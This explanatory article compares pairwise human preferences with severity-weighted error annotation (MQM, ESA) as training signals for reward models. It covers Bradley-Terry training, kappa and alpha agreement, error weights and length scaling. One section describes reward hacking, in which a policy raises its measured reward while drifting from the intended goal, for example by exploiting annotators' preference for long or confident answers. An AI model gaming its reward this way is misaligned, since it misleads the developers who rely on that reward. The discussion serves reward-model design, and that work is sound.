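# Error taxonomies and overall preferences as training signals for reward models

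## What are the two ways of turning human judgment into a reward?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, called the policy. Developers use these scores to train the policy. The best-known policies trained this way are chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human verdicts on sample answers, train a reward model to predict those verdicts, and use it to score far more answers than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two 2011 papers on learning from comparisons instead of hand-written numerical rewards. According to the survey, the motive is that success is hard to define formally in many tasks and hand-written rewards tend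 to have loopholes.

Human judgments can be holistic or itemised. A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on an output or a pair of outputs, with no reasons required. An itemised judgment is a set of separate marks, such as a list of errors and how serious each one is, which a fixed rule converts into a score. Chatbot developers have relied mostly on holistic judgments, while translation researchers have worked on itemised ones since at least 2014.

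### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure starts with a prompt and two candidate answers, A and B. An annotator picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the next step, which borrows a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

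P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and a difference of 0 would give 0.5.

To train the reward model, developers take an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and feed it the annotated pairs. For each pair they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over all pairs is low. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences,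 and only the model's size is unusual. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset of human preferences, starts its training from a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and no score stands for "free of errors". The gap between two scores also depends on how much annotators agree. The best-fitting gap is about 1 if 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, and zero if they split evenly. Noisy labels therefore shrink the difference in reward between good answers and bad ones.

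Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to "A" or "B" before training.

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most implementations subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. A newer variety, the generative reward model, writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. The human labels used to train it can still be plain preferences, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, even though the critique may look itemised.

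### One answer, judged both ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils, and whether it is different up a mountain. The chatbot replies, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain it boils at a higher temperature, because the air is thiner." Water actually boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and "thiner" is a spelling mistake. Another answer is, "100 °C at sea level, lower on a mountain."

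In a holistic comparison, an annotator who knows the physics picks the shorter answer. Another annotator, less sure of the facts, may pick the longer one because it gives a reason and sounds certain. The dataset records each choice as a single letter, without the annotator's reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

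An annotator who itemises errors would instead mark "higher" as a major error and "thiner" as a minor one. Each marked stretch of text is an error span, and each level of seriousness has a severity weight. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the main error taxonomy for translation, typically gives a major error 5 penalty points and a minor one 1, so the first answer gets a penalty of 6 and the rival gets 0. A rubric is a related tool that lists weighted criteria, such as "states that the boiling point falls with altitude", and is often written for one prompt.

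The list of errors holds more information than the single letter naming the preferred answer, but it doesn't supply knowledge the annotator lacks. An annotator who believes that water boils hotter on mountains will miss the error in "higher" in either format. Annotators also have no text to mark when an explanation is missing, so the curt answer keeps its perfect score unless the taxonomy has a category for omissions. And somebody had to decide in advance that one major error is as bad as five minor ones. In a holistic judgment, each annotator weighs errors privately, and perhaps differently from one answer to the next.

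### Two factors, four designs

The two annotators in the boiling-point example differed in two ways. One judged holistically and saw two answers together, while the other itemised errors and could work through one answer alone. These are separate choices, so combining them gives four possible designs.

| | Pointwise (one output at a time) | Side-by-side (outputs for the same input together) |
|---|---|---|
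| Holistic | Rate one answer from 1 to 5 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Itemised | Standard MQM; checking one answer against a rubric | MQM on two translations shown together |

"MQM" and "pairwise choice" sit at opposite corners of this grid, bottom left and top right, so they differ both in whether annotators mark errors and in whether they see a second output. If annotators agree more in one design than in the other, either difference could be the cause, or both. A researcher has to stay within one column to isolate the effect of itemising errors, and within one row to isolate the effect of comparing outputs.

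*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that allows this. Professional translators annotated the same machine translations in three of the four designs: pointwise MQM, side-by-side MQM, and a side-by-side choice on a five-point scale with no error marking. The rankings of translation pairs differed most between pointwise MQM and the side-by-side choice. Song and colleagues attribute this to both differences between the two designs, which are whether translators see the translations side by side and whether they mark errors.

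There are reasons to expect that seeing two outputs together matters in its own right. Psychologists have long assumed that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. In error annotation, if two translations contain the same mistake, an annotator who sees them on separate days may mark it in one and miss it in the other, creating a score difference that doesn't reflect quality. This is less likely when the annotator sees both at once.

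A third factor, less obvious than the other two, is who does the annotating. MQM studies tend to employ professional translators. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models for chatbots as the product of pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers. Figures from the two literatures therefore also differ in the annotators' skill and the subject matter. Song and colleagues controlled for this by having the same three people annotate each translation in all three designs.

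Developers can train a Bradley-Terry reward model on ratings or itemised error judgments by first converting them into preferences. Given several rated answers to a prompt, they can pair the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one and treat the result as a preference. Lambert cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, as an example. With error penalties, the output with fewer penalty points is preferred, and equal penalties make a tie.

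### How to measure agreement

If two people independently label the same answers and often disagree, their labels are an unreliable basis for a reward. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. It can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two annotators each sort the same 100 chatbot answers into "acceptable" and "faulty". Each labels 95 acceptable and 5 faulty, but they label different answers faulty.

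| | Annotator 2: acceptable | Annotator 2: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: acceptable | 90 | 5 |
| Annotator 1: faulty | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. Yet two people who handed out these labels at random, in the same proportions, would both say "acceptable" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both say "faulty" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

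kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so these annotators agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The low figure is fair, since they never agreed on which answer was faulty. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) makes the point with utterances in dialogue, 95% of which were statements.

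If the two labels had been equally common, 90% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.8. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a remembered preference, balances its two labels by design, and agreement of 99.25% gives a kappa of 0.985. The labels in error annotation are very unbalanced because most words in a decent translation contain no error. Two annotators could therefore agree about nearly every word while finding none of the same mistakes.

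Kappa in this basic form also counts every mismatch as equally bad, which suits names of categories better than scores. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels, and lets the researcher define how far apart two labels are:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators give three translations penalties of 0 and 1, 5 and 5, and 10 and 6. If any mismatch counts as full disagreement, alpha is 0.29. If disagreement is the squared difference between the scores, as is usual for numerical scales, alpha is 0.78, because the annotators roughly agree on which translation is good and which is bad. The labels are the same in both calculations, so an alpha is hard to interpret without the distance function used to measure disagreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008) acknowledge this in *Inter-Coder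 Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, though they recommend such weighted coefficients.

Social scientists conventionally treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as good, draw only tentative conclusions from a value between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data with anything lower. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that agreement between human annotators on MQM scores was well below 0.667 on a public test set. Applying the convention strictly would mean discarding what translation researchers regard as their best human data. Song and colleagues, however, describe alphas between 0.2 and 0.4 as "fair" agreement.

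The 0.67 cut-off has several weaknesses for fine-grained work. Di Eugenio and Glass showed that two ways of estimating chance agreement can put the same data on opposite sides of it. Alpha also compares the annotators' disagreements with the spread of scores in the data, so it falls when all the translations are about equally good, even if the annotators are no more careless. Fine-grained schemes also give annotators more ways to differ. Two annotators who spot the same mistake may still disagree on whether it is major or minor, which puts their scores four points apart.

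Artstein and Poesio hold that how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose of the study, and training on thousands of labels is a different purpose from drawing a conclusion about one text. When alpha is calculated with squared differences, a value of 0.3 means that about 70% of the variation in individual scores comes from disagreement between annotators and only 30% from real differences between texts. That is poor for a single score, but averaging several scores improves reliability. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, the mean of three independent annotators would have a reliability of about 0.56, and the mean of ten about 0.81. A low alpha is therefore a reason to try collecting more labels, either per item or overall, before abandoning the scheme. In a later chapter, Artstein argues for using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, such as unusually hard items,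 which a single overall coefficient can mask.

Some researchers measure agreement in other ways. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports how much two annotators' error spans overlap, character by character, with half credit where they disagree on severity. It also reports how often the annotators' scores put two translations in the same order. Neither measure corrects for chance the way alpha does, so the figures can't be compared directly with alphas.

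### Reliable, valid and hard to game

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that different people applying the same instructions get similar results. Validity means that the label measures the quality it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio say that showing validity requires reliability, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because two observers may share a prejudice. If every annotator in the boiling-point example had preferred the longer answer because it sounded confident, alpha would have been perfect even though the label was wrong.

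Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random disagreement, up to a point, but doesn't correct a bias that the labellers share. If ten people all favour confident answers, averaging their judgments gives a more precise measure of how confident the answers are. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while preferences generated by AI models have low noise and high bias, so the AI labels would look better if they were judged only on agreement.

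A third problem is reward hacking, which Kaufmann and colleagues define as behaviour that maximises the specified reward but deviates from the intended objective. In practice, the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones from the same task. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at earning it on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress toward the intended goal.

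Even reliable and valid labels can produce a reward that a policy can exploit. Annotators judge a limited sample of answers, and many scoring functions fit that sample equally well. During training, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, which may include answers unlike any a person has judged. Random disagreement in the labels probably gives the policy less to exploit than a consistent bias does, because a consistent preference for long answers, for example, rewards every extra sentence.

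Each property therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can measure reliability by having several people label the same items. To test validity, they need an outside standard, such as verified facts or the judgment of better-informed people. To test whether a reward is hard to game, they have to train a policy against it and then check the results with a measure not used in training.

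## How does severity-weighted error annotation produce a score?

Translation researchers have tried several ways of turning human judgments into scores, mostly at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups submit systems that translate the same texts, and human judges evaluate the output. The organisers have changed their method several times, usually to fix a fault in the previous one.

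### From overall ratings to error lists

At the first WMT competition, in 2006, judges rated each translation's adequacy (how much of the original meaning survived) and fluency (how natural and grammatical the text was) on separate five-point scales. The organisers compared judging methods the following year. According to Denkowski (2010), judges agreed more with one another and with their own earlier answers when they ranked translations of the same sentence than when they used the two scales. Ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016.

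A rank doesn't show whether either translation is good, and the judgments were still noisy. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed to evidence that judges who saw the same pair of translations twice agreed little with their own earlier judgments. In 2017 WMT switched to Direct Assessment, in which a judge rates one translation on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. Its proponents argued that the scale evens out judges' individual habits. Judges concentrated on adequacy because earlier fluency ratings had correlated closely with adequacy ratings.

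A rating out of 100 doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. WMT also collected many ratings from crowdworkers and researchers instead of professional translators. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) warned that as machine translation improved, noise or bias in the judges' ratings could hide the remaining differences. They had professional translators use MQM to annotate errors in leading translations from the 2020 competition. The new ranking differed sharply from the official one and put every human translation above every machine translation. But professionals who used a simple scale from 0 to 6 also ranked the human translations first, so much of the change probably came from using better annotators, not from itemising errors.

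MQM is expensive, and trained annotators are hard to find for some languages. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as rating it directly. As a compromise, they proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors without classifying them, then rate the translation from 0 to 100. For its latest competition, WMT (2026) planned an ESA-based evaluation in which annotators see several translations together.

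### Marking errors with MQM

MQM came out of European Union research projects that began in 2012. It is a framework with a large hierarchy of error types, from which each user selects those relevant to the task. WMT's version follows Freitag and colleagues, whose annotators worked in four steps.

First, the annotator reads the document in order, with the original beside the translation and both split into segments of one or more sentences. The annotator judges each phrase by whether it fits this document, regardless of whether it would look right or wrong by itself. Annotators may go back and revise earlier segments.

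Next, the annotator highlights the error span. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors, but if a single stretch of text has several problems, the annotator records only the worst. For an omission, the annotator highlights the missing passage in the original.

In the third step, the annotator chooses a category. The main categories are accuracy (such as mistranslations and omissions), fluency (such as grammar and spelling), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. If a segment is too garbled for the annotator to separate the errors, they mark the whole segment as non-translation, which replaces all other marks.

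Finally, the annotator chooses a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A reader would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. Neutral marks are for the annotator's own preferences and carry no penalty. Many versions of MQM add a "critical" level, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because whether an error is critical often depends on how people will use the text.

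WMT's recent guidelines describe four degrees of error severity, according to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). The first two count as minor and the last two as major. At the second degree the wording has changed but the message is mostly clear, and at the third the reader is misled. Annotators who differ by only one degree can therefore give the same error different penalties.

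### Adding up the errors

Freitag and colleagues convert the marks into penalty points with fixed weights:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the average of its annotators' penalty point totals. If one annotator finds a mistranslation (major), an awkward phrase (minor) and the wrong style of quotation mark (minor punctuation), that annotator's total is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. If a second annotator finds only the mistranslation and considers it minor, the second total is 1, and the segment's score is the average of the two, 3.55. A system's score is the average over all its segments. In the English–German data, the human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points, and the machine translations between 2.02 and 2.99.

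Minor punctuation errors count for so little because they rarely affect meaning and software can easily correct them. They are included to separate systems that are otherwise equal. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and carries the full 5 points. Apart from minor punctuation and non-translation, an error's category does not affect the score, so a mistranslation and a grammatical error of the same severity carry the same penalty. The categories are still useful for diagnosing a system's weaknesses.

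The length of an error span doesn't affect the score either, so a wrong word and a wrong clause get the same penalty if both are major. To limit the effect of long segments, Freitag and colleagues told annotators to mark no more than the five most severe errors in each, so a segment can't score worse than 25. The drawback is that a segment with nine major errors gets the same score as one with five.

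### Allowing for length

Companies that buy translations need to compare jobs of different sizes, so they usually divide the penalty by the number of words. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) notes this difference between the current MQM standard and WMT's data, in which the points are simply added up for each segment. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the standard calculation:

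penalty per 1,000 words = total penalty × 1,000 / number of words evaluated

raw score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words evaluated)

A 1,500-word sample with 12 penalty points has 8 points per 1,000 words and a raw score of 99.2. Whether that is good enough depends on the client. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept 5 points per 1,000 words, while a buyer of technical help written by users for other users might accept 28. Acceptable raw scores cluster just below 100, so many companies stretch the scale. If a client accepts 20 points per 1,000 words and wants the pass mark to be 85, each point lowers the score by 15/20 = 0.75, and a text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words scores 88.3. Stretching the scale makes the scores for a given client easier to read without changing their order.

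Some schemes also weight error categories. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) multiplies each error's severity by a category weight and recommends judging severity by the error's practical effect on the translation's purpose. A company could give accuracy more weight in contracts and style more weight in advertising.

Researchers often do the same division for single sentences, where the effect of the weights is easy to see. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), from a WMT competition on predicting translation quality, subtracts the penalty per word from 1 and counts a critical error as 10 penalty points. *LQM* (2026), a linguistically detailed version of MQM, counts it as 25 and sets negative scores to zero. A 20-word sentence with one critical error therefore scores 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

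Both formulas divide by the length of the translation, though Lommel and colleagues note that industry usually counts the words of the original. Suppose two translations of one text have penalties of 5 and 6. Dividing both by the original's length ranks the first higher. But if the first is 20 words long and the second is 30, dividing by their own lengths gives 0.25 and 0.20 points per word, so the second ranks higher despite its larger penalty.

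### Letting the annotator set the score

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA partly to avoid these problems. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, and mark omissions on a "missing" tag at the end of the translation. They then choose a score on a slider from 0 to 100, with the marked errors still visible. The guidelines describe four points on the slider: no meaning preserved (0), some meaning preserved (33), most meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes (66), and perfect meaning and grammar (100). *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version with steps of five points and more detailed descriptions.

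The annotator's own rating is the official score. Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons for not calculating it from the error spans. First, if a text and its translation are both repeated, the MQM penalty doubles although the quality is the same. Second, one mistake can cause errors in several places. In their example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means entering data. The correct verb would have been a verb of motion, which takes a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked both the verb and the auxiliary. A formula would count two errors, but the annotator could see that they were the same mistake and gave the translation 70.

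The rating can also reflect faults that annotators can't attribute to a specific word. In the annotator tutorial, one translation sounds unnatural but has no errors to mark, and annotators are told to rate it about 70. Under MQM, a translation with no marked errors gets a perfect score.

An ESA score is therefore a holistic judgment in which annotators weigh the errors themselves after marking them. To test whether this loses information, Kocmi and colleagues also calculated MQM-style scores from the ESA error spans. They ran ESA with two groups of annotators and compared both kinds of score with an independent, high-quality set of MQM annotations of the same translations. The annotators' ratings correlated slightly better with the MQM scores in both groups (rank correlations of 0.227 against 0.170 in one, and 0.250 against 0.236 in the other), even though MQM scores are themselves sums of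 weighted errors. All four correlations are low, however, and the study covered only English–German.

### Why one formula doesn't suit every length

Dividing by word count allows twice as many errors in a text twice as long. Lommel and colleagues argue that people don't judge long texts this way. They quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. Under the linear rule, a seven-page sample should fail at about seven major mistranslations, but the evaluators wanted to fail it at three or four. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have already met several errors become more alert to the next.

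Their multi-range theory divides samples into three sizes. They consider an error score too uncertain to use for samples below about 250 words, or one page, unless the sample is the whole text. For these small samples they recommend statistical quality control, which estimates the risk of accepting a bad text or rejecting a good one. For medium samples, up to about 5,000 words, the linear formula works when the sample is close to the length for which the client set the pass mark. For larger samples they propose a logarithmic curve, which can also cover the medium range.

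Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, develop the curve. If x is the number of words and E(x) the highest acceptable penalty, then

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

The number of points a client accepts at each of two text lengths determines a and b. In the paper's example, the client accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words, which gives a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288. The linear rule uses only the 1,000-word limit.

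| Sample length | Linear limit | Logarithmic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 1.25 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 words | 5 points | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 words | 10 points | 7.0 points |
| 5,000 words | 25 points | 10.1 points |

In this example the two limits stay within 20% of each other only between 579 and 1,460 words.

The evidence for the curve comes from quality managers at three large companies. Gladkoff and colleagues asked them how many minor errors they would accept in samples of 1 to 20 pages, presented the lengths in random order, and told them not to calculate. In all three sets of answers, the number of acceptable errors rose more slowly as the samples got longer. Gladkoff and colleagues list only one client's answers in full. That client accepted one error per page in samples of two to five pages, then 6 errors in seven pages, 7 in ten and 8 in twenty. These answers support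 a lower tolerance in long documents, but up to 1,250 words they fit the linear rule exactly. They are also managers' intuitions, which nobody checked against readers' experience.

How much this problem matters for reward models depends on how developers use the scores. If they compare two translations of the same text and measure length in the source text, the acceptable penalty is the same for both, and the translation with fewer penalty points scores better under either rule. The shape of the curve matters when a model learns to predict scores for texts of very different lengths. The warning about short samples is harder to dismiss, since most translation segments are well under 250 words. But Lommel and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions about individual jobs, not with training on thousands of labels.

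### From penalties to a preference

Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B, of the same text, has six minor ones. If a minor error counts for 1 penalty point and a major error for 5, A gets 5 points and B gets 6, so A is preferred. If a major error counts for 10 points instead, A gets 10 and B is preferred. Changing the weight reverses the preference label in the training data even though the annotated errors are the same.

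The two translations tie when the major weight equals B's extra minor errors divided by A's extra major errors, which here is 6/1 = 6. A wins if the weight is lower, and B wins if it is higher. A translation with fewer errors of both kinds wins at any weight, so the choice of weight can change the winner only when one translation has more major errors and the other has more minor ones.

Small details of the rules can also decide a close pair. If two of B's six errors are minor punctuation errors, its penalty is 4.2 and it beats A even with a major weight of 5. If none are punctuation errors but the annotator follows Freitag and colleagues' limit of five errors per segment, B's sixth error goes unrecorded and the pair ties at 5. A preference label also doesn't record how close the decision was. Penalties of 5 and 6 produce the same label as penalties of 5 and 25, although one disputed minor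 error could have reversed or tied the first pair. Developers could discard pairs with small gaps, but they would lose many comparisons between good translations.

Some evaluators fail any translation that has a critical error, however good the rest is. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, reports results using the overall score alone and with this rule added. Lommel and colleagues say that many quality systems have such a rule. It makes sense for a medical text, because good style can't make up for a dangerous instruction.

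### What justifies a weight?

Published schemes agree that a major error is worse than a minor one, but not by how much.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older MQM guidelines, as Freitag and colleagues report them | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | not used |
| *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Lommel and colleagues (default) | 1 | 5 | 25 |

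Freitag and colleagues chose the major-error weight of 5 by experiment. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled the annotations to see how stable the ranking of systems was under each. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. The experiment also compared whole systems, whose scores are averages over more than a thousand segments. At that level the weight hardly matters, because major errors alone put the systems in almost the same order as the full score. Preference labels for reward models compare single pairs of outputs, where the weight can decide which output scores higher.

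*Error Span Annotation* tests the weights more directly. Each ESA annotator both marks errors and rates the translation, so Kocmi and colleagues could look for the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The best fit counted a major error as 4.8 minor ones, close to 5. But the annotators may have learned this ratio from the tutorial, where they were told to give 80 to a translation with one minor error, and 20 or 5 to translations with one major error. Those scores deduct 20 points from 100 for a minor error and 80 or 95 for a major one, which is 4 to 4.75 times as much. The same analysis offers some support for WMT's practice of not dividing by length. Ratings correlated more strongly with the number of major errors in a segment (−0.52) than with that number relative to the segment's length (−0.37).

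*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights for judging how well translations of user-generated content preserve emotion. The study adopted weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors as the most stable set. That set had a ranking correlation of 0.27, while the other three had about 0.05. A correlation of 0.27 is still low, so this is weak evidence for any of the four sets.

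Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation that derived its weights from past decisions. Its evaluators had marked errors for years but accepted or rejected translations on overall impression. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, while some with twenty had passed. The organisation worked out how many errors, on average, was the limit of acceptability. It then tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to that limit, and tested the best set on live translations. It still asks evaluators whether the score matches their feeling about the text.

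This approach and the ESA analysis both tune the itemised score to match holistic judgments. The formula then applies the average evaluator's priorities more consistently than individual evaluators would, but the weights also include any bias the evaluators share in weighing errors. Justifying the weights independently would require measuring how much errors harm readers, for instance through the mistakes they make when following translated instructions, and none of these four attempts did that.

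The practical meaning of a weight can also change if annotators become stricter or more lenient about what counts as major. In Kocmi and colleagues' 2024 study, about a third of the ESA error spans were major. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that 49.1% of the 561,481 spans in WMT's 2026 human evaluation were major. The languages, systems and annotators all differed, so the translations may have had worse errors. But if annotators now use the label more freely, a weight of 5 exaggerates the seriousness of some errors that earlier annotators would have called minor.

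Developers can at least check how much their choice of weight affects the preference labels. Freitag and colleagues regard the list of errors as the basic record, from which people with different priorities can calculate different scores. A developer who keeps the lists can recalculate every preference with a major-error weight of 3, 5 or 10 and count how many labels flip, which isn't possible with a dataset that records only overall preferences.

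## How well do annotators agree when they mark errors?

When two people mark errors in the same translation, one may notice a mistake that the other overlooks or finds acceptable. If both notice it, they may highlight different words, choose different categories, or disagree on whether the error is minor or major. An MQM penalty depends mainly on which errors an annotator marks and how serious they seem, so disagreements about these affect a reward more than disagreements about the exact words or the category.

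### What annotators disagree about

Lommel, Popović and Burchardt tested MQM with translators from commercial translation companies in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (2014). For each of four language directions (English to and from Spanish and German), three to five translators marked errors in a set of 150 sentences. Most of the sentences were machine translations, and each needed only one to three corrections, so that errors would rarely overlap.

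The translators differed widely in how many errors they marked. In the Spanish–English set, one translator marked 98 errors and another marked 255 in the same sentences. When Lommel and colleagues compared the translators' marks word by word, kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30.

Three translators disagreed about three errors in one machine-translated Spanish sentence. The machine had written "había sido" ("had been") instead of "había ido" ("had gone"). One translator highlighted only "sido", while another highlighted both words. The sentence also had a phrase in the wrong order, which an editor could fix by moving either three words or five, and the translators highlighted different stretches. Only one translator marked "Es" ("is") where the meaning was "you are", although a native speaker the researchers consulted said it was definitely an error.

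Even the category of that last error is debatable. It is a mistranslation if the correct word is "eres", the informal "you are". If the speaker should be using the formal "usted es", the error is an omission because the pronoun is missing. It could also be a grammatical mismatch between the verb and an unspoken "you". An error is a departure from some better version of the text, so annotators who imagine different corrections will see different errors.

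Whether translators disagreed more about the presence of an error or its exact location depended on the type of error. In German–English, they disagreed on whether a sentence had a word-order error in 8.9% of cases, but on exactly which words were out of order in 24.2%. Mistranslations showed the opposite pattern. Depending on the language direction, only one of the two translators reported a mistranslation in 23% to 27% of cases, while they disagreed on the exact words in only 4% to 8%. Some of the disagreement came from labels that were hard to tell apart. Translators often used "terminology" for a single wrong word and "mistranslation" for a longer stretch.

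Lommel and colleagues also found that the translators knew less about linguistics than the researchers had assumed. The translators could correct an error without knowing the grammatical term for it. The researchers therefore simplified some categories and wrote a decision tree for choosing between them, though they expected some disagreement to remain.

A word-by-word kappa of 0.30 probably understates how well these translators would agree on a reward. Disagreement over whether to mark "sido" or "había sido" lowers kappa but doesn't change an MQM penalty. The gap between 98 marked errors and 255 is more serious because it directly changes the score.

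### Do the scores agree?

Freitag and colleagues measured agreement on scores instead of individual words. For each language direction, they used two separate pools of six professional translators. One pool marked errors with MQM, and the other rated translations from 0 to 6 without marking anything. Three people from each pool judged every segment. To make the methods more comparable, they sorted the MQM penalties into seven bands to match the seven points on the rating scale, then measured how often pairs of translators agreed.

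| | MQM: average agreement (lowest and highest pair) | Rating from 0 to 6: average agreement (lowest and highest pair) |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.584 (0.536 to 0.663) | 0.304 (0.221 to 0.447) |
| Chinese–English | 0.412 (0.356 to 0.488) | 0.169 (0.008 to 0.517) |

This is some of the best early evidence that itemising errors helps annotators agree. Both groups were professionals and both methods were pointwise, so neither expertise nor side-by-side comparison explains the gap. Agreement also varied less between pairs of raters under MQM. In Chinese–English, the best-matched pair under the other method agreed more than any MQM pair, but the worst-matched pair hardly agreed at all.

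The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. The pools contained different people, and with only six in each, a few careless or unusual raters could have made a large difference. The bands also favour MQM. The lowest band holds segments with no penalty, and the next covers scores above 0 and up to 5 points. If two translators find the same single error and one calls it minor (1 point) while the other calls it major (5 points), their scores fall in the same band and count as agreement. Popović and Belz (2022), in *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, add that Freitag and colleagues don't specify exactly how they calculated agreement. The method matters because most segments in the English–German data probably fell into the lowest two bands, which would produce much agreement by chance.

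The MQM annotators also differed in strictness. In English–German, the average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 points for the most lenient annotator to 2.45 for the strictest. In Chinese–English, it ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. Annotators also focused on different kinds of errors. One English–German translator marked fewer accuracy errors than colleagues but more awkward style, a category that another translator barely used.

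When different people score the two outputs in a pair, the better output can lose because its annotator was stricter. Having one person score both largely removes this problem, because general strictness raises both penalties. Freitag and colleagues found that comparisons between systems were more accurate when the same translators rated the same sentences for each system. They also estimated that coming close to the ranking from their full data would take 951 single ratings for English–German and about four times as many (3,720) for Chinese–English, where agreement was lower.

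The formula that turns marks into a score can change the agreement figure too. Popović and Belz used Croatian machine translations of English film and product reviews, in which four people had marked words that changed the original meaning. When they counted the marked words in each text, alpha was 0.705. When they divided the same counts by the length of the text, alpha fell to 0.567. The annotators had inserted a tag wherever something was missing, and each tag made the text longer. If two annotators each count two errors in a five-word sentence but only one of them adds a tag, one score is 40% (two of five words) and the other is 33.3% (two of six).

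An alpha based on counts can also overstate agreement. In one of their examples, two annotators marked two words each but chose different words, so their counts matched perfectly. This may be harmless for a reward model that learns only from total scores, but one that learns from the error spans themselves would get contradictory training signals.

### Evidence from 70 language pairs

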